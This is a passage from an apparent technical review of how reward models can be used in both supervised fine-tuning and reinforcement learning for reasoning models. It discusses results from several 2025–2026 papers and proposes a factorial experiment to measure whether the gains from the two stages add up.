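| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model | One answer | Majority vote of eight | ORM's choice from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| 7B | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| 72B | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

The ORM's lead over the majority vote shrank from 3.9 points for the smallest model to 0.6 for the largest. It still beat the majority vote after reinforcement learning, whereas the Math-Shepherd PRM described earlier fell behind. Yang and colleagues did not train a version without the ORM in one of the stages, so their report does not show how much each use contributed. The newer models also had more and better pre-training data than their predecessors, which rules out a simple comparison between generations.

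AutoTraj uses the same standard of quality in both stages, rather than the same reward model. Gong, Yue and colleagues developed it in *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) for models that reason with a search engine and a code interpreter. They generated 20,000 attempts at 10,000 problems. They counted attempts with wrong answers as low quality and scored the correct ones with a formula that gave 40% of the weight to avoiding words such as "maybe" and "recheck", 30% to being short and 30% to avoiding repetition.

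The SFT data consisted of 5,938 good attempts and 7,178 acceptable solutions that a larger model produced by rewriting the other attempts, for a total of 13,116 examples. A reward model was trained to prefer each rewritten solution to its original. In GRPO, the reward model's score was added to the reward with a weight of 0.2, but only when the answer earned some credit for correctness.

In about 79% of the pairs, the original had a wrong answer. The reward model could often rank these pairs by correctness alone, but in GRPO it was used mainly to distinguish between answers that already had credit. The remaining 21% trained it more directly for that use.

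Gong and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the method from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training:

| Training | AIME24 | GSM8K | 2Wiki | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.33 | 77.63 | 28.00 | 6.40 | 28.84 |
| SFT, then GRPO without the trajectory score | 3.33 | 78.85 | 28.50 | 5.20 | 28.97 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the trajectory score | 23.33 | 79.98 | 29.50 | 7.00 | 34.95 |

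(2Wiki asks questions that require several documents, and HLE is a set of difficult expert questions. Both use a measure of overlap with the reference answer.)

Five of the six points that the trajectory score appears to add come from solving seven AIME24 problems instead of one. The average gain on the other three tests is 1.3 points. Across all nine benchmarks in the paper, the gain is 4.1 points, of which 3.5 come from ten more correct answers on three small mathematics contests. The experiment isolates the effect of the trajectory score after SFT but does not test the score without SFT, so it cannot show whether the benefits of the two stages are additive.

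Average output length fell from 531 tokens without the trajectory score to 251 with it. This saves computation, but it is also expected, because the quality formula favors shorter outputs. Gong and colleagues also report that reasoning quality rose from 0.78 to 0.88, but they measured it with the same formula that had shaped the training data, so an independent measure would be better evidence.

Two other systems for answering questions with a search engine reuse a learned process reward. In *ProRAG*, Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026) start with ordinary SFT and then train a PRM on comparisons between alternative next steps. They use the PRM first to choose sound steps from correct solutions for a second round of SFT, and then again in reinforcement learning. The second round is meant to make the policy produce more steps that the PRM scores highly, because reinforcement learning has little to reinforce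 when such steps are rare. They report that both the second SFT round and the combination of step and outcome rewards were critical to the gains.

Wen, Dong and Dou (2026), in *SmartSearch*, score search queries instead of reasoning steps. In their example, a search for Kevin McCarthy's birthdate returns the politician, while adding "actor" returns the right person. Their process reward combines a rule against redundant searches with a model that judges whether each search was useful. They use this reward to filter the SFT data, to rank pairs of attempts in an intermediate stage of preference training, and as part of the reinforcement learning reward. They report that all three stages contributed.

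In some other work, training with process rewards added less after SFT than without it. *FaithMed* (2026) trained models for medical reasoning with a reward for each step. Without SFT, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 8.7 for a 4-billion-parameter one. After SFT, the gains were 6.1 and 5.3 points. These gains include everything that reinforcement learning added, whereas the 3.0 and 5.0 points for ReasonFlux-PRM measure its advantage over an answer checker. Combining the outcome reward with one process score for the whole attempt gave little benefit after SFT, and sometimes made results worse.

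*Socratic-Zero* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Three stages of training raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 9.64% to 11.98% without initial SFT, and to 28.02% with it. This is consistent with SFT making reinforcement learning more effective, but the larger gain includes any improvement from SFT itself.

### Why gains might add up or cancel

SFT can make a reward model more useful by changing what the policy writes. ReasonFlux-PRM was trained on long thinking traces, so it may judge them more accurately than the shorter answers that a general model writes. Better SFT can also produce more groups that contain both good and bad rollouts. This would make any reasonable reward model more useful, which is consistent with the growing benefit from the Qwen PRM.

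Gains in percentage points don't reliably show whether two stages interfere. Suppose each stage multiplies the odds of using a good method by nine. A policy that starts by using the method 10% of the time will use it 50% of the time after SFT and 90% after reinforcement learning, a gain of 40 points from each stage. If the policy starts at 50%, it goes to 90% and then 98.8%, so the second gain is less than 9 points. If it starts at 2%, it goes to 16% and then 62%, so the second gain is much larger than the first.

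In the joint experiment, ReasonFlux-PRM still helped more after SFT, multiplying the odds of a right answer by 1.58, compared with 1.18 without SFT. The difference is about 1.2 standard errors under the same assumptions as before, so it could still be due to chance.

Using one reward model in both stages can reinforce its mistakes. If the model wrongly favors cancelling the 6s in 16/64, SFT data selected with it can contain many examples of that method, and reinforcement learning can then reward the method again. An answer checker would accept these solutions because 1/4 is correct. AutoTraj has a more plausible version of this problem. Its formula penalizes the word "recheck" in the SFT data, and its reward model learns from pairs built with the same formula. A policy could therefore learn to avoid useful checking in both stages. Two different reward models would be less likely to share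 such a bias, though they might if they were trained on similar data.

SFT may also make rollouts more alike in quality, and so harder for the reward model to tell apart. Suppose the rollouts' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Errors then account for 10% of the variance in the scores. If SFT reduces the standard deviation of true quality to 0.05, errors account for half of the variance, and GRPO would amplify them.

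Selecting the highest-scoring solutions can also narrow the SFT data. Easy problems tend to have tidy solutions, so ranking by score may favour them and leave out difficult problems or unusual methods. Gong and colleagues raise this objection to filtering, so they rewrite poor attempts instead of discarding them. Rewriting raised the share of problems longer than 60 tokens by up to 3.2%, which they take as a sign of greater difficulty. ReasonFlux-PRM's selection takes the top 1,000 by score alone. Given the earlier evidence that varied solutions help later reinforcement learning, a selector that balances score with variety might do better.

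### An experiment that would settle the question

Jiang and colleagues observe that developers usually run SFT and then reinforcement learning, but that no one has systematically studied how to combine them. Studying this for reward models requires a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of SFT data and reward.

A suitable version would use two reward models, A and B. Researchers would build three SFT sets from one pool of correct solutions: one chosen at random, one by A and one by B. They would fine-tune the same model on each set, then run reinforcement learning from every checkpoint with an answer checker alone, the checker plus A, and the checker plus B. Let $y(d,r)$ be the final accuracy with SFT data $d$ and reward $r$. Three comparisons matter:

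- **Carry-over from data selection.** $y(A,\text{checker}) - y(\text{random},\text{checker})$ shows whether A's choice of SFT data still helps after ordinary reinforcement learning.
- **Interaction between the stages.** $[y(A,A) - y(A,\text{checker})] - [y(\text{random},A) - y(\text{random},\text{checker})]$ is zero if the gains simply add up, negative if they overlap and positive if each makes the other more effective.
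- **Effect of reusing a model.** $\frac{1}{2}[y(A,A) + y(B,B) - y(A,B) - y(B,A)]$ shows whether the same reward model in both stages works better than two different ones.

The last comparison matters because using A twice can give the best final score even if reuse lowers scores on average. Suppose using A in both stages gives 89%, using B in both gives 86%, and both mixed combinations give 88%. The average effect of reuse is then $(89 + 86 - 88 - 88)/2 = -0.5$ points, but using A twice still scores highest because A is the better reward model.

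Measuring an interaction takes twice as many runs of each combination as the earlier rule gives for comparing two methods, because the estimate contains the errors of four results instead of two. Detecting an interaction of $\delta$ points takes roughly $32(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs of each combination, where $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ is one point and the interaction is two, each combination needs eight runs, or 72 for the full design with one model family. Measuring the effect of reuse to the same precision takes a quarter as many runs. A smaller experiment with random and A-selected data, with and without A in the reward, would need 32 runs and could answer the first two questions.

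Each repeat should begin with a new SFT run, since repeating only the reinforcement learning would miss the variation between fine-tuned checkpoints. The SFT sets should have the same number of tokens and a similar mix of easy and hard problems. The other controls, including a judge of the reasoning that was not used in training, can follow the earlier design for a fair comparison.

Researchers should also measure accuracy, pass@64 and the share of mixed groups for every checkpoint before reinforcement learning starts. If A's data raises accuracy but lowers pass@64, and its advantage then disappears during reinforcement learning, narrower data is a likely cause. If pass@64 does not fall but A's scores rise while the independent judge's ratings fall, the policy has probably learned A's biases.
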